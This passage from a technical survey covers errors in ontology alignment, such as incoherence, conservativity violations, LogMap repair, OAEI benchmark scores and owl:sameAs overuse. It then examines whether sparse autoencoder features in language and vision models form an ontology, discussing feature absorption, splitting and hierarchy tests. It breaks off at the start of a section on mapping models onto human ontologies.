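Finally, a correspondence may depend on a condition that nobody has recorded. The second conference's Submission and Paper have the same members in a year when the committee accepts everything. An equivalence recorded that year becomes false as soon as the committee rejects a manuscript, even though neither ontology has changed.

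### Classes that can have no members

Take two new ontologies, A and B. In A, Paper is a kind of Document. B comes from a stationery supplier, so its Paper is a kind of Material, and one of its axioms is that no Material is a Document:

$$\mathrm{Paper}_A \sqsubseteq \mathrm{Document}_A, \qquad \mathrm{Paper}_B \sqsubseteq \mathrm{Material}_B, \qquad \mathrm{Material}_B \sqcap \mathrm{Document}_B \sqsubseteq \bot$$

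The symbol $\bot$ stands for a class with no members. A matcher that compares names equates Paper with Paper and Document with Document. Anything in the merged class Paper must be a Document, because of A, and a Material, because of B. Nothing can be both, so Paper can have no members. If someone enters manuscript P17 as a Paper, the merged database contains a contradiction. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the database's answers become worthless.

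In *Detecting and Correcting Conservativity Principle Violations in Ontology-to-Ontology Mappings*, Solimando, Jiménez-Ruiz and Guerrini call an alignment *incoherent* if it makes at least one class that could have had members unable to have any, and *coherent* if it does this to no class.

A few bad correspondences near the top of a hierarchy can affect everything below them. OAEI's *Mapping repair in the large biomedical ontologies* (2012) reports that one system's alignment of the anatomy ontology FMA and the cancer thesaurus NCI left 48,743 classes, 27% of the total, with no possible members, while LogMap's alignment left nine. Human curation doesn't prevent the problem. Jiménez-Ruiz and Cuenca Grau note that over 6,000 classes lost all possible members when FMA was merged with the clinical vocabulary SNOMED through UMLS, a carefully curated medical thesaurus.

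The coherence test detects a wrong mapping only if the mapping conflicts with axioms the designers wrote down. If the stationery supplier had left out the axiom that no Material is a Document, equating the two Papers would be just as wrong, but the alignment would be coherent.

### Distinctions that disappear

An alignment can also introduce errors without causing a contradiction. Suppose A has separate classes for Author and Speaker, while B has only Participant. A matcher equates Author with Participant, which looks reasonable, but it also equates Speaker with Participant, so Author and Speaker become the same class. If Ana wrote a paper and sent Ben to present it, the merged system will list Ana as a speaker and Ben as an author.

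Every class here can still have members, so the alignment is coherent. What it violates is the *conservativity principle*, which states that an alignment should not create new relations between the classes of one of the original ontologies. With $M$ for the alignment and $\models$ for "it follows that", the violation is:

$$A \not\models \mathrm{Author} \sqsubseteq \mathrm{Speaker}, \qquad A \cup B \cup M \models \mathrm{Author} \sqsubseteq \mathrm{Speaker}$$

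Solimando and colleagues met this problem in Optique, a European project that gave oil and gas engineers access to company databases. The engineers wrote queries using terms from one ontology, while the data was attached to another. In the engineers' ontology, exploration wells and exploration boreholes are separate classes, the first under Well and the second under Borehole. A matcher linked the database's class ExplorationWellBore to both. An engineer who asked for wells would therefore also have received exploration wellbores, and nothing in the results would have shown that the alignment was responsible.

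Not every new relation is a mistake. OAEI (2025) lists the most common violations in that year's Conference track. Some are absurd, such as a record of attendance becoming a kind of city. Others are plausible but wrong, such as every presenter becoming an author of a paper. But one makes every invited speaker a conference participant, which is probably true, and the ontology's designers may just not have written it down. So OAEI warns that some violations can be "false positives". A program can find all of these violations in the same way, but someone who knows about conferences has to separate the true relations from the false ones.

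### How LogMap repairs an alignment

LogMap turns both hierarchies and the alignment into simple if-then rules. Each equivalence becomes two rules, one for each direction. For each class in turn, LogMap assumes that something belongs to it and follows the rules to see whether they lead to a contradiction. If they do, it traces which correspondences were involved and deletes enough of them to remove the contradiction.

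Jiménez-Ruiz and Cuenca Grau give an example from FMA and NCI. In FMA a secretion is a bodily substance, and smegma is one kind. NCI's Cellular Secretion is a process. LogMap initially pairs the two because both go by the name "secretion", and it also pairs the two classes called Smegma, correctly. Starting from FMA's Smegma, the rules then lead in two directions:

- FMA Smegma → FMA Secretion → NCI Cellular Secretion → NCI Biological Process
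- FMA Smegma → NCI Smegma → NCI Anatomy

An NCI axiom states that nothing is both Anatomy and a Biological Process, so FMA's Smegma can't have any members. Deleting either the rule from Secretion to Cellular Secretion or the correct rule from FMA's Smegma to NCI's Smegma would fix this. Logic alone doesn't show which to delete, so LogMap needs other evidence, such as how well the neighbours of the two classes in each rule match.

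Even the better choice can leave part of the mistake in place, because the rule in the opposite direction, from Cellular Secretion to Secretion, doesn't contribute to this contradiction. If that rule stays, a biological process counts as a kind of bodily substance, and none of the axioms in the example rules that out.

LogMap also sacrifices some thoroughness for speed. Its if-then rules leave out part of what the ontologies' axioms express, so it can miss a contradiction, though any contradiction it finds is real. Jiménez-Ruiz (2019), in *LogMap Family Participation in the OAEI 2019*, adds that it takes the first repair it finds instead of comparing all of them. The standard version repairs only incoherence, while a variant called LogMapC also enforces the conservativity principle.

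Solimando and colleagues found a neat way to repair conservativity violations with the same machinery. They treat two classes of an ontology as disjoint unless one contains the other or they have a subclass in common. A new relation between such classes then produces a contradiction, which LogMap's repair can remove. For Author, Speaker and Participant, at least two of the four rules have to go, and there are three ways to choose them:

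| Rules deleted | What remains |
|---|---|
| Participant → Author and Participant → Speaker | Author and Speaker are both narrower than Participant |
| both rules between Speaker and Participant | Author is equivalent to Participant |
| both rules between Author and Participant | Speaker is equivalent to Participant |

If everyone who writes or presents a paper also takes part, the top row is correct. The other two rows keep a false equivalence and lose a true relation. All three remove the violation by deleting the same amount, so a program that minimizes deletions can't tell which is correct. When confidence scores differ, the method deletes the correspondence with the lower score. That worked in the oil example, where the link between ExplorationWellBore and the exploration well had a confidence of 0.6 and the link to the borehole had 0.8. But the method depends on these scores, and the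 Conference results showed that many systems set them all to 1.0.

### What a repair discards

Repairing an alignment can delete much of it. Solimando and colleagues found 1,321 conservativity violations in the Anatomy reference alignment, even though it is the work of specialists. The faster version of their method removed all of these by deleting 491 of 3,032 correspondences, or 16% (counting each equivalence as two). On the oil ontologies, the slower version deleted 49 of 102, or 48%. They call this a "better safe than sorry" approach and defend it for Optique, where they didn't want the alignment to produce unexpected query results.

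Valentina Ivanova and Patrick Lambrix, whose work Solimando and colleagues cite, do the opposite. They treat a violation as a sign that the original ontology is incomplete, so they keep the correspondence and add the missing relation to the ontology. This would be the right response in the case of the invited speakers but a terrible one for the record of attendance. It also requires permission to change the ontologies, which the Optique team didn't think it had.

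Any correspondence that a repair deletes becomes a new omission. A reader of the repaired alignment can't tell whether LogMap never found a missing correspondence or found it and removed it to avoid a contradiction.

### Accuracy scores and logical damage

The F-measure gives little warning of these problems. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues report both kinds of damage for the 21 pairs of ontologies in the 2025 Conference track. Four of the seven systems are shown here:

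| System | F-measure | Recall | Incoherent alignments (of 21) | Conservativity violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIN | 0.65 | 0.68 | 7 | 111 |
| LogMap | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0 | 21 |
| Matcha | 0.63 | 0.53 | 9 | 90 |
| LSMatch | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0 | 2 |

ALIN has the best F-measure, but a third of its alignments leave at least one class with no possible members. LogMap scores only 0.01 lower, and none of its alignments have this problem. Across all the systems, Rejected_Paper was among the classes that most often lost all their possible members. Anyone who had merged the ontologies using those alignments could not have recorded a rejected paper without contradiction.

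A low violation count isn't always a sign of quality. LSMatch has the fewest violations partly because it proposes so few correspondences, and an empty alignment would have none. The organizers also removed both kinds of violation from the reference alignment before computing these F-measures. Against an older, uncorrected version, ALIN, LogMap and Matcha all score 0.68.

OAEI's rankings give developers little reason to repair their output. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues compare LogMap with the top systems in the tracks outside biomedicine. In the three tracks where another system came first, the winner did no repair. The gap was large in one of these, the Knowledge Graph track, where the winner scored 0.88 and LogMap scored 0.77. LogMap's users therefore sometimes give up a good deal of accuracy, although other differences between the systems may account for much of that gap.

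### When most of the true relations are overlaps

OAEI's *BeyondEquivalence* track (2025) requires systems to identify broader, narrower, overlapping and disjoint classes as well as equivalent ones. Two classes overlap if they share some members and each has members the other lacks, like the red cars and the Chevrolets in Smith's traffic survey.

Half of the track's ten datasets come from industrial standards for classifying products, which companies use in catalogues and purchasing. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues give the number of each relation in the reference alignments. Two of the pairs look very different:

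| Standards | Equivalent | Broader or narrower | Overlapping | Share equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETIM and eClass | 2,371 | 1,016 | 291 | 64% |
| eClass and UNSPSC | 329 | 1,884 | 55,573 | 0.6% |

An alignment that listed only equivalences would fairly represent how ETIM and eClass relate, but for eClass and UNSPSC it would leave out more than 99% of the known relations. A matcher that treated its best candidates as equivalent would turn many overlaps into false equivalences. eClass has 7,349 classes here and UNSPSC has 19,600, so most of the possible pairs are unrelated. Where classes are related, the two standards have mostly grouped the same goods in different ways.

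Current systems do very badly on such data. The best score for eClass and UNSPSC came from MDMapper, a system built for product catalogues. *MDMapper Results for OAEI 2025* (Liu, Hansen and Grode, 2025) reports an F-measure of 0.0021 for this pair, compared with 0.44 for ETIM and eClass. The score is low partly because equivalences are a very small share of the correct matches. A system that found all 329 equivalences and nothing else would have a recall of only 0.006 and an F-measure of about 0.011. MDMapper's precision on this pair was also low, at 0.12, so most of the matches it proposed were wrong.

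The organizers also used a more forgiving measure, isAmong. It replaces each correspondence with the set of subclasses it implies, and gives partial credit where the predicted and correct sets overlap. MDMapper's score for eClass and UNSPSC rises to 0.056 on this measure. No system averaged above 0.13 across the five product datasets, or above 0.20 across all ten.

Recording overlaps correctly leaves the user with more work, which may be one reason people prefer equivalences. If Paper is narrower than Submission, every paper is a submission, and a program can move the records across. If two classes merely overlap, a program can't use an item's membership in one to determine whether it belongs to the other. An accurate alignment of eClass and UNSPSC would therefore mostly list places where someone has to look at the individual products.

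### A validator who makes mistakes

One remedy is to have a person check the proposed correspondences. In some runs of OAEI's interactive track, the simulated user who validates them gives the wrong answer at random at a fixed rate. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues scored the results in two ways. One score uses the real reference alignment. The other uses the reference alignment as altered by the validator's mistakes, so it shows how good the result would look to someone who believed all the validator's answers. ALIN's F-measures on the Conference ontologies were:

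| Validator's error rate | True F-measure | F-measure by the validator's answers |
|---|---|---|
| no validator | 0.665 | not applicable |
| 0% | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| 10% | 0.708 | 0.814 |
| 20% | 0.635 | 0.828 |
| 30% | 0.574 | 0.842 |

With a validator who was wrong 30% of the time, ALIN did worse than it had with no help. But it scored better than it had with a perfect validator when the reference alignment was altered to match the validator's answers. This is because ALIN builds the validator's mistakes into its alignment, and the altered reference contains the same mistakes.

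An error rate of 30% does so much damage because most of the questions concern wrong correspondences. At that rate ALIN asked about 523 correspondences. Only 23.6% of the validator's "yes" answers were right, compared with 95% of its "no" answers. These figures imply that about 60 of the 523 correspondences were correct. The validator would have approved roughly 40 of those, along with about 140 of the roughly 460 wrong ones.

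LogMap was much less affected. It sent the validator 246 correspondences, fewer than half as many as ALIN, and its true F-measure was 0.680 with the worst validator, compared with 0.686 with no validator. Its score measured against the validator's answers fell to 0.639, so the errors made LogMap's result look worse than it was.

Real people don't make mistakes at random. The shared name could mislead two people who check the pair Paper and Paper, and then a second opinion would add confidence without adding much evidence. The simulation doesn't include shared mistakes like this, which would probably make the problem worse.

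### Identity links and graded relations

The largest case of overstated matches is on the public web. Organizations that publish linked data often connect their records with *owl:sameAs*, a relation from the web ontology language OWL. It means that two names refer to the same thing, so anything true under one name is true under the other. It also means that if *a* is the same as *b* and *b* is the same as *c*, then *a* is the same as *c*.

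Halpin, Hayes and colleagues (2010) examined a random sample of these links in *When owl:sameAs Isn't the Same*. They found that publishers used the relation for various weaker connections as well as for identity. Some links joined things that were merely very similar. In others, both names referred to one thing, but a statement acceptable in one context was not acceptable in the other, which is again the problem of hidden conditions. For example, a drug as a chemical compound and the same drug as a marketed product might share a molecular formula, but only the product has a price.

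Because the links chain, a few false ones can join large groups of unrelated records. *sameAs.cc* (Beek, Raad and colleagues, 2018) gathered more than 558 million owl:sameAs statements and computed everything that followed from them. The largest group contained 177,794 names that were all supposed to refer to one thing. It included names for Albert Einstein and many countries, as well as an empty piece of text.

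Weaker relations were available by then. SKOS, a 2009 web standard for thesauri and similar vocabularies, has five relations for matching concepts: exact, close, broader, narrower and related. Exact matches chain in the same way as owl:sameAs links, but close matches don't, so that small differences can't add up over a series of links. A publisher unsure whether two concepts are identical can therefore limit the harm by recording a close match.

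SSSOM, a later standard for sharing mappings, adds information about where a correspondence came from. *A Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings* (Matentzoglu, Balhoff and colleagues, 2022) describes a table format in which each row gives the two entities, their relation and a justification, such as a name match or a curator's review. A row can also record the confidence, the author and the versions of the two ontologies. It can state that a relation does not hold, so readers can distinguish a rejected pair from one that nobody examined.

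These formats can record a partial mapping accurately, but somebody still has to choose the right relation, and software does this poorly. OAEI has a track on pharmacogenomics, the study of how genes affect responses to drugs. Each item to match combines drugs, genetic factors and their effects on patients, and the possible relations include identical, close, more specific, more general and related. Under the strict scoring rules, answering "identical" is wrong if the reference has "close".

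No system entered this track in 2025, so Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues tried several that had entered other tracks. None produced a usable alignment on the full tasks. LogMap found no matches between the items because they have no names. When the organizers added names, it found matches, but altering the drugs, genes and effects attached to an item did not change those matches.

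## Do a model's internal features form an ontology?

Programs can catch many bad correspondences between human ontologies because designers have written down which classes contain or exclude others. Nobody writes such statements for a neural network. Gruber defines an ontology as an explicit specification, so a model has none until someone writes it. Alignment depends on how much of that specification a person could derive from the model rather than invent. They would need a list of entities, a way to tell what belongs to each class, subsumption relations (which classes contain others), and rules for drawing inferences.

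Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, asked whether language models have ontologies of their own. They trained a small classifier on the activations of two models, ELMo and BERT, to recognise named entities such as people, places and dates. They gave the classifier 32 internal classes for sorting the entities but didn't tell it the entity types. People formed a group of their own with ELMo's activations, while with BERT's they shared a group with countries and nationalities. Michael and colleagues treat neither grouping as incorrect, since they wanted to describe the models' own categories.

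But the number of categories depended partly on the method. The training objective included terms that rewarded the classifier for using many classes and for assigning each phrase clearly to one. BERT's entities fell into the equivalent of seven equally large classes with these terms, and about three without them.

### Lists of features that depend on the tool

The same problem affects sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether an SAE's features form a list that is unique, complete and *atomic* (no item breaks down into others). They compared SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features, all trained on one layer of the small language model GPT-2.

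The first test was to add features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction of the activations improves, the smaller dictionary lacked some information. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the combined one counts it twice. The smaller dictionary turned out to be incomplete as well as coarse, since 657 of the 1,536 features in the larger one had no close counterpart among its 768. One of the 657 is active on the phrase "make sure".

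Larger dictionaries can also merge separate concepts into compound features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features describes a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine features can have one for every combination, so it needs only one to describe a blue square. The sparsity penalty favours the nine compounds, although they add no information.

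To look for compound features, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a first one with 49,152 features. The second SAE represented each direction using about four components. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's components, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The components explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

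Features can also *split*. Leask and colleagues cite a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary, three features replaced it, one each for letters, digits and encoded plain text.

Human ontologies differ in similar ways. One conference ontology may have a class for rejected papers, while another represents them by combining Paper with a decision, and a complex correspondence can connect the two. But a designer adds a class for rejected papers because the organizers need one, whereas an SAE may include "blue square" just because its dictionary is large enough.

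Even SAEs of the same size can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of the small model Pythia 160M. The SAEs received the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose then paired the features one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, much as an ontology matcher might pair classes. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each.

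Only 42% of the features met this standard. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% did. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, a typical SAE had about 35% of its features unmatched in any of the other eight.

Some of these unmatched features look meaningful. One is active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner, which had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10, responded to groups of characters inside longer words. On average, though, descriptions predicted activity better for features that recurred in more dictionaries.

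The overlap also depends on the kind of SAE. Paulo and Belrose used the TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input. SAEs with a sparsity penalty, which Templeton and colleagues used, agreed more with each other, and earlier studies of them on GPT-2 had found over 90% of features in common. But those dictionaries were smaller, and the overlap fell as Paulo and Belrose increased the size. One-to-one matching also misses features that correspond to two or three in another dictionary, so the 30% figure understates how much information the dictionaries share. It is still too low to be reassuring for aligning individual features with human classes. If a dictionary has no feature for some concept, another training run might well produce one.

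### Concepts that occupy a curve

An SAE's dictionary gives each concept a direction, but some concepts may not have just one. Leask and colleagues mention work by Engels and colleagues on a group of GPT-2 features that form a cycle for the names of weekdays. An idealized version places day $k$, with Monday as 0, at the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right).$$

Monday is then 0.87 from both Tuesday and Sunday, and 1.95 from both Thursday and Friday. Moving forward one day means turning by a seventh of a circle. A single direction can't represent this cycle, because moving forward along a line never leads back to the starting day.

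An SAE might describe the circle with seven features, one for each day, or with fewer features that each cover an arc, such as the weekend. A list of the seven features does not include the fact that Tuesday comes after Monday. That information is still in the angles between the features' directions, and a person could find it there and write it down as a relation.

Other concepts may occupy regions. Shades of colour vary continuously, so someone has to decide where red ends and orange begins. Paulo and Belrose suggest that SAEs trained with different random seeds may divide such regions differently, which would explain some of the unmatched features.

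### Which inputs belong to a feature

The members of the class Paper in the conference ontology are manuscripts, while the members of a feature are the inputs, such as words or images, on which it is active. A feature for academic papers could be active on a sentence about an imaginary manuscript, which belongs in no conference's database. A correspondence between the feature and the class therefore needs some rule for linking texts to the things they describe.

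Which inputs count as members depends on the SAE's design as well as the threshold. In a TopK SAE that keeps 64 features, an image counts as a member only if the feature is among the 64 strongest for that image, so a feature can drop out because others responded more strongly. In an ontology, by contrast, Ana is an author no matter how many other classes she belongs to.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested membership using the first letter of a word, which anyone can check. They studied a public collection of SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 2B. First-letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active features per word, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with many. So the sparsity setting changes which words activate a "starts with S" feature, even when the model is the same.

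### How a general feature loses its members

In one of these SAEs, feature 6510 looks like a "starts with S" feature, with an F-measure of 0.81. It is active on most words that begin with S but not on "short", even though the model can spell "short". Feature 1085 is active on "short" and its variants instead.

Chanin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to find the direction in the activations that indicates an initial S. Feature 1085 points along this direction only about a fifth as much as feature 6510 does, but it is about five times as active, so it adds about as much of the S direction. When they switched feature 1085 off, the model's preference for the correct letter fell sharply. Switching it off had no significant effect if they had first removed the S component from its direction. The feature for "short" had taken over the information that the word starts with S. Chanin and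 colleagues named this *feature absorption*.

The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Suppose the model represents "short" as $a_S + a_{\text{short}}$, the sum of two directions of length 1 at right angles. An SAE can rebuild this perfectly in two ways:

| Dictionary | Active features for "short" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| separate | "starts with S" at strength 1 and "short" at strength 1 | $2\lambda$ |
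| absorbed | one combined feature at strength $\sqrt{2}$ | $1.41\lambda$ |

The word "short" always starts with S, so the combined feature never adds the S direction wrongly, and training favours it. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss when one feature always implies another. In a simulation with four known features, the SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another.

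Absorption is a particular problem for ontology alignment. "Short" is a narrower class than "words that start with S", but the two features are never active together. A matcher that compared their members would find no overlap and could conclude that the classes are disjoint. The same SAEs also contained harmless splits, such as separate features for lower-case and upper-case L, which together cover the words that start with L. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, with higher rates in larger and sparser ones.

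### Testing features for a hierarchy

Newer SAE designs try to preserve general features alongside specific ones. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, set out seven requirements for a good hierarchy and tested six kinds of SAE against them. Their running example is tennis:

| Requirement | What it means for "tennis" and "tennis racket" |
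|---|---|
| Interpretability | people can understand both concepts |
| Hierarchical abstractness | "tennis racket" is more specific than "tennis" |
| Sibling similarity | "tennis racket" resembles the other children of "tennis", such as "tennis serve" |
| Activation implication | when "tennis racket" is active, "tennis" is active too |
| Activation dominance | when both are active, "tennis" is usually at least as strong |
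| Frequent refinement | when "tennis" is active, at least one of its children usually is too |
| Conditional correlation | "tennis" tends to be stronger when its strongest child is stronger |

Activation implication comes closest to subsumption. For a parent $p$ and a child $c$, its score is

$$s_{ai}(p,c) = P(A_p = 1 \mid A_c = 1),$$

where $A$ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if not. If "tennis racket" is active on 100 images and "tennis" is active on 92 of them, the score is 0.92. Complete absorption would give a score of 0. In an ontology, the corresponding axiom allows no exceptions.

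The hierarchy here is also looser than subsumption. A racket is not a sport, so "tennis racket" is not a subclass of "tennis". Images with a tennis racket might, however, be a subset of images related to tennis.

Grandien and colleagues trained the SAEs on activations from three models that process images: CLIP, trained on images and text together; DINOv2, trained on images alone; and the multimodal model Gemma 4 E2B. Each SAE had about 6,140 features. The baseline was an ordinary TopK SAE. Two *Matryoshka* SAEs learn several reconstructions at once, one by nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones and the other by doing the same with sets of active features. EWG-SAE applies different sparsity penalties to different groups of features. MP-SAE chooses features one at a time, each to account for what the previous ones left over. H-SAE has a built-in tree of 361 parent features with 16 children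 each.

Only H-SAE comes with a hierarchy. For the others, Grandien and colleagues built one from 500,000 images, linking a parent to a child if the parent was active in at least 90% of cases where the child was, with more weight on strong activations. They removed noisy features and redundant links, then scored the hierarchies on 500,000 other images (they used smaller samples for Gemma). The results for CLIP, averaged over three training runs, were:

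| SAE | Features in the hierarchy | Parent–child links | Features at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 3,011 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 2,641 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 1,683 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 6,170 | 1,147 |
| MP-SAE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 5,776 | 0 |

The 90% rule guarantees high activation implication for most of these hierarchies, so a high score on that measure is weak evidence that the model has a hierarchy. The other measures are more informative. The TopK SAE did well on abstractness and sibling similarity, which suggests that even ordinary features can form sensible groups. But a parent was rarely active at the same time as any of its children, and the strengths of parents and children were largely inconsistent.

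Grandien and colleagues call the second problem *soft absorption*. The general feature stays active but weakens as the specific feature strengthens, whereas in the hard form that Chanin and colleagues described, it is inactive. Soft absorption occurred in a substantial number of families in every kind of SAE. Setting a threshold on "tennis" could therefore exclude some of the clearest pictures of tennis.

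The Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity performed best overall and was the only one to produce a hierarchy of any depth. Its bird features include chicken features, which divide further into features for roosters, hens and eggs. But about 1,700 of its features were active on mostly the same images as their closest sibling, so some of the detail may be duplication.

H-SAE has a built-in tree, but that isn't enough to make its features an ontology. Parent and child features were active together by design, but the parents were usually more specific than the children, and many of the children had no clear meaning. To check the abstractness score, Grandien and colleagues applied it to the human-made hierarchy of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The score was 0.94 for ImageNet and close to zero for H-SAE.

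In the hierarchy from CLIP, one feature for "pool" has swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables under it. Grandien and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's training on text, where the same word covers all three. An ontology matcher makes a similar mistake when it pairs two classes because both are called Paper, but here the confusion seems to be in the model itself, so an accurate account of CLIP's concepts would have to include it.

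The broad pattern was the same for all three models, but these tests cover only images. The scores rely on similarity between the models' own representations of images, so people might not find a hierarchy sensible even if it scores well. Because the 90% rule uses only joint activity, a different extraction method might produce better hierarchies.

### Graphs built from features

An ontology also has relations such as "writes" and "assesses". In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) built graphs with labelled connections from SAE features. They ran a biology textbook through a Gemma model and kept the features specific to biology, using history and geology textbooks for comparison. They then connected these features in two ways.

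One graph records which features occur together. The strength of a connection is the overlap between the sentences where the two features occur, much as an ontology matcher can compute the overlap between two concepts from their shared instances. The overlap is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which feature is broader. It also doesn't show whether one is a kind of the other or textbooks just tend to mention them together, as with lungs and oxygen.

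The other graph has directed edges from features in layer 20 to features in layer 21. It is built with a *transcoder*, a sparse network that predicts the activations in one layer from those in an earlier one. An edge means that both features were active on a particular sentence, along with a transcoder unit that connects their directions. This is evidence of a path through which one feature may contribute to the other. Winnicki and colleagues say the most important next step is to add edges based on measured contributions to the model's computation. Even a confirmed contribution would describe how the model processes a sentence, and wouldn't show that the first concept is a kind of the second or that one follows logically from the other.

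An automated step then writes a phrase for each edge, based largely on sentences where the connection appears. If those sentences are about lungs supplying oxygen, the phrase may describe the biology correctly without describing anything the model represents as a relation.

The graphs recovered some of the textbook's organization. Features for different chapters gathered in different regions, and subchapters on the respiratory system were distinguishable within their chapter's region. The selection method partly explains this result, because one of the criteria for keeping a feature was that its activity concentrated in particular chapters. Winnicki and colleagues present the graphs as a basis for studying a model's reasoning later and don't claim that the graphs already describe it faithfully.

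Researchers can also build a graph from the similarity between feature directions, but it has a similar limitation. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found features for sugar, honey and bee close together in Gemma 2 2B, on the border between food and animals. The graph shows only that these features are close, whereas a human ontology would include the relation that bees make honey. Finding the features also depended on machine-written descriptions.

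None of these graphs contains axioms. An axiom can state that nothing is both a person and a document, which lets a program reject any record that describes something as both. When two features are active together for the first time, their co-activation statistic changes, but this isn't an error.

### The case for atomic features

The evidence so far might suggest that SAE features are mostly products of the tool. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there may be a stable list underneath. They assume that a model represents each input $x$ as

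$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and at most $K$ of the $M$ strengths $z_i(x)$ are above zero. The directions must also be different enough that one can work out the strengths from $f(x)$. If the inputs include a rich enough variety of combinations, Peng and colleagues prove that no other dictionary can represent every input exactly with fewer than $K$ active features. A dictionary with fewer entries would need at least $2K$ for some inputs.

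This seems to conflict with the blue square example, where a compound feature was the sparser choice. But that compound has a fixed mixture of blue and square, so it can't exactly represent an input that is strongly blue and only faintly square. Compounds are useful approximations when the dictionary or the number of active features is too small.

Peng and colleagues derive a *recovery principle* from this. With suitable sparsity, an SAE should find the most common concepts in its training data, and a larger SAE should keep these and add rarer ones. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE. When SAEs were trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of their directions matched, compared with a median of 1%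 for principal component analysis, a standard method that also finds directions in data.

The theory also predicts that general features lost to splitting or absorption should return in larger dictionaries. Peng and colleagues tracked the feature for "starts with a" and measured its recall on words with four different beginnings:

| Features in the SAE | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
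| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

In the middle row, most of the general feature's members have moved to separate features for ab-, ap- and as-. In the largest SAE, the general feature covers nearly everything, and the specific ones exist as well. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active features per input as the largest ones, so overly strict sparsity may be the main cause. The largest SAE on Google's Gemini embedding model contained 114,762 parent–child pairs, some of which form chains such as food, potatoes, hash browns.

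When a child concept always comes with its parent, the theory doesn't completely fix their directions. One can subtract some of the parent's direction from the child's and compensate by raising the parent's strength. Each feature is still active on exactly the same inputs as before. This ambiguity therefore matters little for an ontology, which defines its classes by their members.

Peng and colleagues also argue that curved concepts fit the theory, because a few features whose activity overlaps can trace out a curve. They found small sets of features that do this for dates and colours.

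This is the best evidence so far that part of the list of features belongs to the model. It is consistent with Paulo and Belrose's finding that the most frequently active features were the most likely to recur in every dictionary, although some frequent features did not. Common concepts may be stable while rarer ones vary from run to run. But the theorem holds only if the assumption about $f(x)$ does, and the tests used embedding models. Peng and colleagues leave for later work the token-by-token activations that most SAE research examines.

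A useful ontology also doesn't have to be unique. Companies use both eClass and UNSPSC, although the two standards group many of the same products differently. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size of the dictionary to suit the task, and Paulo and Belrose regard SAE features as a practical way to divide up activations. This is a reasonable defence of using SAE dictionaries, provided that anyone who maps one records which dictionary they used and doesn't describe it as the model's complete set of concepts.

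### What the model supplies and what the analyst adds

Guarino and Giaretta's distinction between a conceptualization and an ontology fits this evidence well. A feature with a threshold is the kind of rule they called a concept, since it classifies any input, including inputs nobody has tried. So a model plausibly has something like a conceptualization, and a labelled dictionary with edges is an ontology that someone has written to describe that conceptualization.

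| Part of an ontology | In the model | Added by the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | activations, probably with a core of recurring directions | the size of the dictionary, the random start, and where to divide curves and regions |
| Membership | graded responses to inputs | the threshold, the sparsity setting, and the step from inputs to things in the world |
| Subsumption | regularities in which one concept accompanies another | the decision that 90% is enough, and corrections for absorption |
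| Relations and rules | paths by which some features affect others | the names of the relations, and any claim that a rule has no exceptions |

A matcher could therefore already compare the members of features with the members of human classes, as long as it allows for absorption. Logical repair like LogMap's is further off, because any axioms about the features would be guesses about the model. If a correspondence then led to a contradiction, the error might be in the guessed axioms rather than the correspondence.

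## What has been found by mapping models onto human ontologies?

Researchers can compare a model with a human ontology without first deciding whether the model has one of its own. They take classes that people have defined and look for evidence of each in the model's activations or outputs. Several groups have tried this, using the ontology's axioms, its hierarchy, or the examples that experts have sorted into its classes.

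### Reading classes from a network's activations

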